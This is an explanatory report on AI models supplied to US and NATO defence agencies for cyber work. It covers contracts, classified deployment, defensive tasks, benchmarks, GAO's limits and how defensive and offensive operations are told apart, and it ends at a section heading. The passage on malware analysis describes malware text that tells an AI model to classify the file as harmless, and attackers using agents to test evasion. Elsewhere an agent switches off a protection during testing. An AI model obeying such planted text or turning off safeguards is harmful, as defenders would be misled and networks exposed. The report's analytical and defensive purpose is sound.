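# Cybersecurity Work by AI Companies for Defence Agencies: Scope, Dual Use and Oversight

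## The agencies, the companies and the basic terms

Since about 2024, companies that develop advanced AI models have supplied them to military and intelligence agencies for uses that include computer security. The agencies include US Cyber Command, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NATO's communications agency. The companies include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceX. An agency may get only a model, or it may also get tools for using the model or engineers who fit it to the agency's own networks.

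Much of the work is protective. Staff use the models to search software for flaws, follow up suspicious activity and test repairs. But the same models can also help an attacker find flaws to exploit. They are usually called dual-use, which here means useful for both defence and attack in cyberspace. Dual use matters more with these customers than with most, because Cyber Command and the NSA each have protective and intrusive tasks.

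### A flaw and its repair

An invented example illustrates most of the basic terms. Suppose a company sells a program that lets supply offices keep their invoices on a web server. A clerk logs in and asks for invoice 4017, and the server sends it. The server checks that the clerk has logged in, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the invoice belongs to the clerk's office. Anyone with an account can therefore read every office's invoices by changing the invoice number.

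The missing check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its configuration that someone could use to make a system do what its owner forbids. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability. Here it could be a ten-line script that logs in, requests invoices by number starting from 1, and saves whatever the server returns. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, in this case one more line that compares the invoice's office with the clerk's.

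The vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the company has not issued a fix, usually because it does not know about the flaw. Even after the company releases a patch, the ten-line script still works at any office that has not installed the patch. Real vulnerabilities are often much harder to spot than this one, and an attacker may have to combine several of them to succeed.

### Models, agents and safeguards

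A large language model is a program that responds to text by producing more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using patterns from a very large body of writing and computer code. On its own, it can only return text. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a command line, the window in which a user types instructions to a computer. The model outputs a command, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result to the model as new text. This repeats until the task is finished or reaches a set limit on time or money.

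Suppose an engineer gives an agent the source code of the invoice program, which is the text its programmers wrote, and asks it to look for security flaws. The agent might search the files for every place where the server sends out data, compare the checks, and find the place that lacks an ownership check. It could then start a private copy of the program, log in as a made-up clerk and request another office's invoice. If the copy sends the invoice, the test has confirmed the flaw. The agent can then write the missing line and repeat the request to confirm that it now fails.

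An agent can follow the same loop on a live network. Through a command line, it can list the computers it can reach, find out which versions of which programs they run, and search their logs for unusual activity. Security teams do this on their own networks every day, and intruders do much of it too.

Developers therefore add safeguards in the form of training, filters and monitoring. Training makes the model itself tend to decline certain requests, such as one for a working exploit against a bank. Filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. Monitoring lets the company notice a pattern of misuse and close an account. All of these can hinder honest security staff, whose requests may look just like an attacker's. To address this, some companies offer trusted access, which gives vetted users a model with fewer cyber safeguards than the public version.

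### The customers

US Cyber Command is the American military command for operations in cyberspace. Its *CYBER 101* (2022) divides the command's work into three parts. The command defends the classified and unclassified networks of the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). It helps the country withstand cyberattacks. It also supports the commanders of US forces around the world with its own operations, which can go as far as to "disrupt, degrade, and destroy" the capabilities of foreign adversaries.

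The command's teams roughly follow this division. Its main force originally consisted of 133 teams with almost 6,200 people, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History*. Cyber Protection Teams defend the department's networks, Combat Mission Force teams carry out operations for commanders in the field, and National Mission Force teams watch for adversaries' activity and block it. The command openly combines these roles, and the two swords on its emblem stand for its "dual nature", according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Our Mission and Vision*.

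Cyber Command's spending on AI is small but rising fast. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, reported that the command requested $5 million for an effort called "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027. In the budget documents, the command said it needed the money to process data, identify malicious activity and respond to threats faster than people can. These purposes sound defensive, though "respond to threats" could include more than defence. Officials also told Matishak that pilot projects were scattered across the command, with everyone doing their own "home brew" version, so even insiders may not have a full list of the AI it uses.

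The NSA belongs to both the Department of Defense and the US intelligence community. Its *Mission & Combat Support* lists foreign signals intelligence, which means collecting information from other countries' communications and electronic systems, and cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity work protects national security systems, the government systems that handle classified information or serve military and intelligence work, and produces the codes that secure American weapons. The agency also "enables computer network operations". A 2019 NSA flyer said that gathering adversaries' secrets and protecting American ones are together essential to a third function, network warfare, which it classed as a military operation.

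The NSA has reasons to want foreign systems to be vulnerable and American systems to be secure, but both often run the same software. It shares resources with Cyber Command at Fort Meade in Maryland, and Admiral Michael Rogers took command of both agencies in 2014. The name of either agency on a contract doesn't show whether the model will help protect networks or break into them.

The Pentagon created its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022 by merging older AI efforts, to spread data analysis and AI through the armed forces. The office can award contracts on its own authority and signed the main early ones with AI companies, but it buys largely for others to use. The armed services also make their own arrangements. Harper (2026) reported in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* that the Army chose Amazon Web Services and the technology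 contractor World Wide Technology in October 2026 for a cybersecurity effort called Project Griffin.

NATO's counterpart is the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs the alliance's shared networks. The agency says it has over 3,000 civilian and military staff and a supervisory board with representatives of all 32 member nations. Its security centre defends NATO networks around the clock. NCIA's *Cyber Defence* calls the agency NATO's "cyber defender", and the agency's account of its work includes nothing like Cyber Command's authority to destroy an adversary's capabilities.

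NCIA gives NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, put usage at up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting raw input as well as output. An agent's software typically resends much of the same text to the model at every step, so the amount of distinct code and log data is probably far smaller.

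### From a blanket ban to classified networks

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do with its models, banned all "military and warfare" uses. The company removed those words on 10 January. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) first brought the change to wide notice. The policy still prohibited using the service to harm people, for example by developing or using weapons. OpenAI explained the change partly by pointing to its cybersecurity work. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said that the company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open source software, and that the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

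In late 2024, Anthropic announced that Amazon and the data-analysis contractor Palantir would help bring its models to US defence and intelligence agencies, according to Kundu's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*.

In June 2025 the department signed a direct contract with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, for prototypes. Kundu listed "proactive cyber defense" among its purposes, along with health care for service members and data analysis. The department committed just under $2 million at signing, according to Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*. On 14 July CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling, to develop agents for "a variety of mission areas". The announcement did not single out cyber work.

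In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial models to its whole workforce for unclassified tasks. xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini there in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). By May 2026 the department counted 1.3 million users and "hundreds of thousands of agents". Those agents are unlikely to be much like the one in the invoice example. An official complained that GenAI.mil offered no way to connect other software to the models, saying "I can't build agents" on it (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

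Of the companies with 2025 prototype contracts, only Anthropic at first had models in the department's classified systems, through Palantir. In early 2026, talks between Anthropic and the department broke down over contract terms, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

On 1 May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight other companies to deploy AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI and Google develop models, while Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies. Reflection is a startup backed by the chipmaker Nvidia. By September, Michael told reporters, about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, and users of Maven, a military data platform from Palantir,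 were working with ChatGPT and Grok, as Vincent reported.

### Impact Levels 6 and 7

A classified network is separate from the public internet and carries information that the government has marked as secret or higher. For cloud services, the Pentagon sorts information into Impact Levels according to how sensitive it is and how much harm its loss or corruption could do. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets out the levels up to 6 in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

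| Level | Kind of information |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and unclassified information of low sensitivity |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which the law or government policy protects |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems; GenAI.mil works at this level |
| 6 | Classified information up to SECRET |
| 7 | Top secret and other highly sensitive information; outside the DISA guide |

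At Level 6, the provider must run the service on equipment separate from what its ordinary customers use, and users connect through private links such as the military's SECRET network. The service may still be a close copy of the commercial one. Level 7 is less clearly defined. DISA leaves everything above SECRET to other policies, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) says it covers top secret and other critical national security information.

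The department authorises particular cloud services, never whole companies, and software that runs on another firm's authorised cloud still needs its own authorisation. The agreement with eight companies announced in May therefore does not mean that all eight had models running on secret networks when it was announced. DefenseScoop could not establish which of them already had authorisation. An Impact Level describes the information involved, not the task, so a team that hunts for intruders on a secret military network and a team that plans to break into a foreign one may both work at Level 6.

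### What is not public

In its May release, the War Department named no models, sums or start dates. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were already on contract while others were still finalising details. The department did not disclose how much it was paying them, "if anything". Most of the contract text is not public, and neither are the task orders, in which an agency assigns particular pieces of work under a contract. The task orders matter most here because they could show whether a company's engineers were helping to patch a logistics server or to prepare an operation abroad.

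The public information comes from officials' remarks, budget requests, company announcements and press reports, including one that the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos model. These sources favour defensive work. OpenAI publicised its work with NATO in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, and both the company and the agency had good reason to want it known. Nobody has a similar reason to publish how many tokens an offensive team uses, so the small number of offensive cases on record is weak evidence that few exist.

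## What defensive work for defence agencies consists of

Defensive cyber work means protecting, searching or restoring networks that the defender owns or has permission to enter. AI models now help with six common tasks: reviewing source code for flaws, confirming that a flaw is real, writing and testing a patch, sorting alerts, searching a network for intruders, and analysing captured malware (software written to do harm).

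Suppose an army tracks spare parts with a program that runs on a server at each of its 60 depots. For every delivery, a haulage contractor uploads a compressed file containing a packing list and photographs, and the server unpacks it into a folder. An item's name can include a path to another folder on the server's disk. The programmer overlooked this, so the server puts each item wherever its name points. Someone with a contractor's password could upload a program that replaces the one the server runs every night to count stock, and the server would run the intruder's program that night.

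### Finding the flaw and confirming it

An agent can review the parts program's 400,000 lines of code without reading them in order. It can search for the places where outside data comes in, such as the upload page, and follow the data from function to function until the server stores, displays or runs it. At the unpacking step, the agent finds no check on where the unpacked items end up, so it flags the line.

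Older tools can do some of this. A static analyser searches code for patterns that its makers have listed as dangerous. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. Both are weaker at finding logic bugs, where a program runs smoothly but does the wrong thing, like the invoice server that sent one office's invoices to another. Finding a logic bug takes some idea of what the program is supposed to do, and a language model can look for clues in function names, comments and manuals.

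*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic has tested four ways of finding logic bugs with AI. The company reported flaws in Apple's macOS, the Rust compiler, the Linux component eBPF, and Caliptra, an open design for a security component in chips. The finds are impressive because specialists have examined much of this software for years. However, the company is reporting on its own work, and a list of finds can't show how many flaws the model missed.

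Suppose the agent flags twelve places in the parts program and only one matters. In some of the others, a function elsewhere already makes the missing check. In others, the code is wrong, but only an administrator could take advantage of it, and an administrator can already change anything on the server. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, often gets reports that are correct about the code but wrong about whether it creates a security problem. In his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that AI is "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context".

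Vulnerability reports sent to curl used to be much worse. Stenberg showed an older one in which the function, the crash and the debugging session were all made up. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026, and since then their quality has gone up while the volume has stayed high. Each report still takes hours to days to assess, and better reports take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Several people may also run the same tools on the same code and report the same flaw.

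Confirming a flaw removes many of the false alarms. The agent starts a private copy of the parts program and uploads a harmless test file containing one item whose name points outside the folder. If the item turns up outside the folder, the flaw is real in that copy. The depots' servers may have different settings, such as an upload account without permission to replace the nightly program. The agent may also have switched off a protection while getting its copy to run. An engineer therefore reads the test and repeats it on a clean copy with the depots' real settings.

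This filtering can remove most of a model's findings. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, described a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one in twenty findings became a report. The rest were not necessarily all false, since a filter like this may also merge duplicates and drop minor bugs. An agency that buys only the model still has to pay for the filtering.

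### Writing the patch and getting it installed

The agent's first patch for the parts program rejects any item whose name contains two dots in a row, the usual notation for "go up one folder". The agent repeats its test upload, which now fails, and runs the program's existing tests, which all pass, so by its measures the job is finished.

The engineer who reviews the patch finds two problems. One contractor gives its photographs names like "pallet..7", so the patch would block legitimate deliveries. The attack also still works if a name gives the full path from the top of the disk, which needs no dots. The tests missed both problems because none covered them. The second patch works out where each item would end up and refuses anything outside the folder. The engineer then searches for other uses of the same unpacking code and finds a copy in an old sea freight tool, which needs the same repair.

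According to Stenberg's slides, reports rarely include a fix, but he can usually fix a flaw quickly once he has confirmed it. Fixes may take longer in old military software, where the people who wrote the code may have left and a change can affect equipment that is not connected to the test system.

Administrators then have to install the patch at 60 depots, and a model can help less with this step. They have to back up each server, find a time when the depot can do without it, and check that deliveries still work afterwards. Some servers may sit on isolated networks, so someone has to carry the update in. Even ordinary companies are slow at this. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that 45% of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to patch critical systems (reported in Zorz, 2026, *EU cyber scores look healthy*). If the depots were that slow, finding the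 flaw in an hour instead of a month would still leave them exposed for more than three months.

Attackers may not wait that long. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, cited a Google estimate that the mean time to exploit newly disclosed vulnerabilities is minus seven days. This means that exploitation typically starts before a patch exists, so the army in the example has to find out whether someone used the flaw before it patched the server.

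### Alerts, intruders and malware

Security software on an army network raises an alert whenever something matches one of its rules, such as a login at an odd hour or a changed program file. A large network can produce far more alerts than its analysts can investigate. An AI model can assess each alert in context (the account, recent activity on the same machine, any planned maintenance) and rank the alerts, with a short explanation for each, so that analysts start with the highest-ranked ones.

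Three weeks before the agent found the flaw, the nightly program at one depot changed size and set off an alert. The depot had installed a routine update that day, so the model attributed the change to the update and ranked the alert near the bottom, and nobody opened it. Investigating a false alarm wastes an analyst's afternoon but reveals the error, while a real alert ranked low may never reach a person. One remedy is for analysts to check a random sample of low-ranked alerts every week and count the mistakes.

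Searching for intruders starts from a suspicion instead of an alert. An analyst asks an agent to find every upload in the past year that contained an item with a path leading out of the folder. The agent writes the queries, adapts them to the different log formats at the 60 depots, and finds one match, at the depot with the neglected alert. It then lists every machine that the server contacted afterwards. A model can quickly do this work, which a person would find tedious. But suppose four depots keep their logs for only two weeks. The search finds nothing there, and a careless summary would list them as clean, even though nobody can tell whether intruders got in earlier in the year. The analyst needs to see which logs the agent searched and how far back they went.

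The team also recovers the program the intruder left behind. It is in machine code, which is very hard for people to follow. Standard tools turn it into a long list of basic instructions, and the model suggests what each part does, for example that one part collects passwords and another contacts an outside address every six hours. Analysts run the program on an isolated computer to see whether it does these things. Some malware stays idle when it detects such a test, so a test in which the program does nothing proves little. If the analysts confirm the outside address, they can search all 60 depots for traffic to it.

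Using an AI model adds a risk because the model processes text that the intruder wrote. The malware could contain a sentence telling any AI model to classify the file as harmless, and a model may follow it. Attackers can also test their methods against defensive tools in advance. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the Government Accountability Office, which audits government work for the US Congress, describes one example. In June 2026, investigators found that an attacker had built a test laboratory in which several AI agents tested malicious code against different security products and reported which techniques escaped detection.

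### DARPA's competition

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams entered systems that combined language models with fuzzers and static analysers to find and fix software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open source programs so that they could measure how many each system missed. A system could score by submitting an input that triggered a flaw, and by submitting a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program.

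DARPA planted more than 60 flaws. By its count, the seven systems together found 54 of them and patched 43, at an average of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Security MEA's *AI‑Found Zero‑Days Surge, Forcing Security Model Rethink*, which reports on an industry briefing, says the systems covered 54 million lines of code in four hours.

DARPA ran the competition and wanted it to succeed, but its scoring relied on planted flaws and automatic tests rather than the teams' claims. It remains the best public measurement of the whole process from finding a flaw to fixing it. The total of 54 combines the results from all seven systems, so an agency running just one would have found fewer. The $152 covers running a system, but not the two years that teams spent building it or the time an engineer would need to review each patch. The competition also favoured flaws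 that a program can detect automatically, such as a crash. The flaw in the parts program would suit this kind of scoring fairly well, since a test can check where a file ends up. A missing ownership check, as in the invoice program, would be harder to score without first telling the system who owns what.

AI has since found more vulnerabilities in real software than it did in the competition. In February 2026 Anthropic reported finding more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open source software with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Security MEA. In its report on the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities publicly attributed to AI-assisted discovery. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for vulnerabilities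 in general, so the flaws that AI finds seem about as dangerous as others.

VulnCheck's count is more useful than a company's total because it includes only vulnerabilities in public records. Anthropic reported over 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders, but only 126 had become published entries by the time of VulnCheck's report. Some of the others may still be waiting for a patch, since publication usually comes late in the process.

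### The European review of 27 projects

In November 2026, ENISA and CERT-EU published a review of 27 software projects. They used several advanced models, including OpenAI's, and tools such as OpenAI's Codex security plug-in. The software's maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them (about 84) as genuine.

The maintainers had no model to sell and would have had to deal with any false alarms themselves, so their verdicts carry more weight than a company's. Much of the press coverage, though, drew on OpenAI's summary of the review. The 95% confirmation rate covers all the models together, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI gave no separate rate for its own.

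The 95% figure is also a share of the 88 issues that maintainers assessed at the end of a filtering process, not of everything the models flagged. It is therefore consistent with GitHub and Microsoft's pilot, in which only a small fraction of the raw findings made it through the whole process to become reports. An agency that expected 95% of a model's raw output to be genuine would plan for far too few reviewers.

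The result is also limited because a genuine issue may still be minor, as Stenberg's distinction between bugs and vulnerabilities suggests. The review reportedly tested source code, not running applications (Fox and Lion, *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence*, 2026), so it could not show whether the settings on a real server would have blocked an attack. The review also had no planted flaws, so it could not measure how many flaws the models missed.

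OpenAI reports two smaller European cases in which flaws found using its models were fixed. ENISA found four flaws in programs that EU institutions run, and all four now have published fixes. CERT Polska, the Polish national response team, used the models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the work, checked the findings on real systems, and confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped the attacks they had seen. Both bodies are civilian, but the division of labour is much the same as in the parts example, with people choosing the target and checking the result.

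### What 300 billion tokens can show

NATO's communications agency, NCIA, is the clearest public case of an alliance or defence body using a company's cyber models for protection. OpenAI announced the work on 17 November 2026 and said its Daybreak programme is for reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity, validating vulnerabilities, and developing and testing fixes. Daybreak was also part of NATO's Crossed Swords exercise that month, where participants built and tested their own agents.

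The headline figure was "up to" 300 billion tokens a month, which makes it a peak rather than an average. EconoTimes noted that OpenAI did not specify the period it covered.

A monthly total of 300 billion tokens is a poor measure of the amount of work done. As a rough example, suppose an agent takes 50 steps to investigate an alert and sends an average of 100,000 tokens at each step. Each investigation would use 5 million tokens, so the total would cover 60,000 investigations a month. If the agent were instead looking for flaws in a large program and took 500 steps at 200,000 tokens each, the same total would cover only 3,000 attempts. NATO would use just as many tokens even if many of those attempts failed.

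The figure shows that NATO has gone well beyond a small trial. But OpenAI did not publish how many vulnerabilities NATO had found, patches it had installed or intruders it had caught, and the successes it described in detail came from ENISA and Poland. NCIA seems to be working out the value for itself. Zorz reported that its general manager, Dylan Browne, said the agency would learn about token consumption and costs from wider use, which would also help it "evaluate competing solutions".

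Even less information is available on the American side. OpenAI listed "proactive cyber defense" among the purposes of its 2025 Pentagon contract. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Help DoD With Cyber Defense Under New $200 Million Contract* says the outlet asked the company what those capabilities would be, but gives no answer.

### The Army's protection team of agents

In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians under a colonel, to build AI agents for cyber work. The group began with a few roles, including data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October it had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts and analytic support, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). Human Cyber Protection Teams defend the Defense Department's networks,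 so the agents would take on work like the alert sorting and searching in the parts example.

According to Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, the agents first operate in a sandbox, a closed copy of a network where mistakes do no harm. Human operators check an agent's work, retrain it, and move on with it to the next task. Over time, the command has let agents work in the Army's part of the department's real network. Eubank said the command treats each agent like a human operator with only basic skills, who is "only allowed to do so much", and lets agents do more as they improve.

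"Mapped out" could mean anything from a diagram of roles to a working team, but Eubank also said that the task force had "built those out" and was training the agents, which suggests at least working prototypes. He didn't give the number of agents, their error rate or a comparison with a human team. He said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", but nobody outside the command can judge how much that means without knowing how many tasks the agents have done on the real network and how closely people watched them.

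The task force's work may extend beyond defence. In the armed forces, exploitation analysts usually study how to get into a target's network, and Eubank said the guardrails draw on what people have learned about securing, defending "and attacking a network". However, he described the mapped-out team itself as a protection team.

The Army is also buying agents from companies. Its Project Griffin is meant to produce a set of agents that defend Army networks. The Army received over 100 proposals, narrowed them to ten, and chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology. A separate group, Task Force Secure, will run the agents. The Army awarded the work only in October 2026, so there are no results to judge yet.

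### Limits in the GAO assessment

GAO's assessment is the most useful independent check on these accounts, although it covers cybersecurity in general rather than military cybersecurity specifically. GAO reviewed research and agency documents, interviewed people in government, industry and universities, and held a multi-day expert meeting. It found that defenders can use generative AI to detect vulnerabilities in source code and to quickly analyse large amounts of network information. Most of the risks and challenges that its experts identified also came from generative AI, not from the older forms of machine learning that security teams have used for decades.

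The most basic problem is measuring how good generative AI is at attack or defence. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for this. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts, reached the same conclusion and added that the capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure them. This makes purchasing harder. NCIA wants to compare competing products, but one supplier may report confirmed flaws, another raw findings and a third the number of tokens used, and NCIA cannot convert one measure into another.

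Another difficulty is that a generative model may return different answers to identical input, so an agent that reviews the parts program twice might find the unpacking flaw only once. Running it several times raises the chance of finding the flaw, but also the cost and probably the number of false alarms to check. For critical functions, GAO suggests keeping rule-based tools or manual procedures that can take over when an AI system fails or becomes unavailable. These fallbacks work only if people still know how to use them, and GAO separately lists maintaining the workforce's existing skills as an option.

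GAO's experts also named data quality and privacy, cost, a shortage of AI skills, and difficulty connecting new tools to old systems as obstacles. A better model can't solve the data problem at the depots with two weeks of logs. GAO also warned that generative AI can add new points of attack. An agent with permission to search 60 depots is a valuable target because anyone who steered it could search them too.

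GAO listed 16 options for policymakers to consider, without recommending any of them, and several apply directly to agents that act on live networks. Agencies could require a person to authorise consequential actions, validate a tool's output before and during its use, and check whether the tool is worth its cost. They could also restrict autonomous generative AI in consequential functions until it has been certified.

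The Army's method already includes some of this, since operators check the agents' work and give them more freedom only in stages. It is harder to decide when an agent is ready for the next stage, or as Eubank put it, "how do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" Certification would settle this, but it needs an agreed test, and GAO found that no such test is widely accepted. For now the command has to rely on its own judgement of how the agents have performed so far.

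## How defensive and offensive operations are told apart

The malware on the depot's server contacted an outside address every six hours. Suppose the army's analysts trace that address to a rented server in another country, which the intruder uses to store stolen passwords and send new instructions. The analysts could block the address at their own firewalls, or ask the hosting company to shut the server down. They could log in with a password they found in the malware and look at what the intruder has taken. They could use the same password to wipe the server's disk.

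An AI agent could help with any of these, always with the aim of protecting the depots. Most people would call blocking the address defensive, but many would hesitate to say the same of wiping a disk in another country.

### Four tests

The simplest test is whose network an operation touches. An operation counts as defensive if it stays on systems the army owns, such as its firewalls, and offensive if it reaches someone else's server. An engineer can turn this test into a list of permitted addresses, which makes it the easiest to enforce on an AI agent. But it would class a team that an ally has invited onto its network with intruders.

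One way to tell defensive from offensive operations is to ask whether the system's owner consents. Commercial security testers work with written permission that names the systems, dates and methods. American criminal law uses a similar test. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to computers without authorisation, though it exempts the lawfully authorised work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Consent is harder to establish for an intruder's server, since the intruder rents the machine from the hosting company that owns it. Intruders also often use hijacked machines, whose owners are victims too.

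A third test is the intended effect, which covers both what will happen to the machine and what the people giving the order hope to achieve. Wiping the disk has a destructive effect and a protective aim. People who agree on all the facts of such an operation can still disagree about whether it was defensive, because some judge it by its effect and others by its aim.

The last test is legal authority. In the United States, military operations mostly fall under Title 10 of the US Code and intelligence work under Title 50. The authority determines who has to approve an action and which committees of Congress are told about it. A 2018 law confirmed that the military may carry out secret operations in cyberspace even without open hostilities. Authority shows whether a team may act, but it doesn't show whether the action is defensive or offensive, because a team can be authorised to do either.

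### The categories of US joint doctrine

The American armed forces classify their cyberspace missions mainly by aim. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's public manual, *Cyberspace Operations* (Joint Publication 3-12, 2018), a mission's category depends on what the authority ordering it wants to achieve, regardless of the techniques, unit or software involved.

| Category | Where it happens | Aim | Example |
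|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense network operations | The department's own networks | Keep the networks running and secure against threats in general | Patching the parts program at all 60 depots |
| Internal defensive measures | Inside the defended network | Defeat a particular threat that has got in or is about to | Searching the depots' logs for the intruder |
| Defensive response actions | Outside the defended network, without the owner's permission | Defeat a particular threat that is under way or imminent | Wiping the intruder's server while it controls a depot's machines |
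| Offensive operations | Foreign networks | Any military or national aim other than that kind of defence | Wiping the same server to weaken the foreign army that uses it |

The doctrine differs most from everyday language on response actions. Most people would call breaking into someone else's network to damage it an attack. The Joint Chiefs class response actions as defensive, even though they accept that some may physically destroy enemy systems and amount to a use of force. When an American official says that a tool is for "defensive cyberspace operations", this could therefore include breaking into a foreign server, which the term "internal defensive measures" would exclude.

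The doctrine also classifies the actions within a mission as security, defence, exploitation or attack. These are "defined exclusively by the types of effects they create", according to the text in The Lightning Press' *Cyberspace Operations*. The doctrine therefore allows an officer to order an attack action as part of a defensive mission. A single order can also cover several types of mission. An AI company told only that its model will support a defensive mission does not know whether the model will help to attack something.

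The public manual is somewhat out of date. The Joint Chiefs revised it in December 2022, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines 'expeditionary cyberspace operations'* (2023), and the new edition is unclassified but open only to people with a Defense Department access card. The revision added a definition of operations that forces carry out from physical or tactical positions. The main categories seem to remain in use. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) still divides the field into offensive, defensive and network operations, and the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command also uses the terms "DODIN Operations" (for the department's information network) and "Internal Defensive Measures" for its own work.

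### Where espionage fits

Suppose the analysts log in to the intruder's server, copy the list of stolen passwords and change nothing. This is cyber espionage, even though the aim was to find out which accounts to lock. It isn't defensive in the everyday sense, because they had no permission, or an attack, because they damaged nothing.

Official documents differ on how to classify quiet entry into a foreign network. A presidential directive of 2012, which Edward Snowden leaked the following year, treated "cyber collection" as separate from both defensive and offensive operations. IT Law Wiki's *Cyberspace operations* reproduces that definition. In the Joint Chiefs' manual, such entry by a military team is an exploitation action, which belongs to either an offensive mission or a defensive response. An intelligence agency that does the same thing under its own authority is doing intelligence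 work. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), a set of slides from NATO's cyber defence centre, lists exploitation as a third kind of mission beside offence and defence.

It makes sense to treat espionage separately from destructive operations, because states routinely spy on each other in peacetime and international law has no general ban on it, while a destructive operation can start a serious conflict. But the separation is weaker in practice. An intruder who can run commands on a server to read its files can often delete them too, so the owner who discovers the intruder faces someone who could do both.

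### Defend forward, persistent engagement and hunt forward

The Department of Defense introduced "defend forward" in its 2018 cyber strategy. It means acting outside American networks to "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity well below the level of armed conflict. Cyber Command's approach to this is called persistent engagement. The command reasons that adversaries probe and steal all the time, so a force that only responds to major attacks will steadily lose ground. It therefore tries to stay in constant contact with them, which can mean watching their networks, exposing their tools or disrupting their work.

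In a hunt forward operation, US Cyber Command sends a team at a partner country's invitation to search agreed networks alongside local staff. The command sent a team to Ukraine in December 2021, about two months before Russia's full-scale invasion. These operations help the partner find intruders in its systems and give the United States information about malware that may later appear in American ones.

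The depot example shows why an uninvited action might be called defensive. If the army blocks the server's address, the intruder can rent another server within minutes. The first server may also control machines in other organisations that don't know about the intrusion. Wiping the server could protect them all and stop an attack that the army would otherwise not see until it arrived.

But the intruder can also rent a new server after a wipe. In autumn 2020, according to press reports, Cyber Command disrupted Trickbot, a criminal network of infected computers that officials feared could interfere with the US election. Its operators soon began to rebuild it. Such an operation may still be worthwhile if a few weeks of disruption matter, as they might before an election.

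The word "imminent" poses a more basic difficulty. If adversaries are always active, as persistent engagement assumes, some threat is always under way, and a commander could describe almost any operation against them as a response. The category has a clear limit only if the commander has to name a particular threat and explain how the operation would stop it. Other governments can use the same reasoning to justify operations against American networks.

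A mission that American doctrine classes as defensive may not count as self-defence under international law. The UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence against an armed attack, and most intrusions fall far short of that. A government that disables a foreign server will usually need another legal justification, such as that it is taking a proportionate countermeasure against another state's unlawful act.

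### Five hard cases

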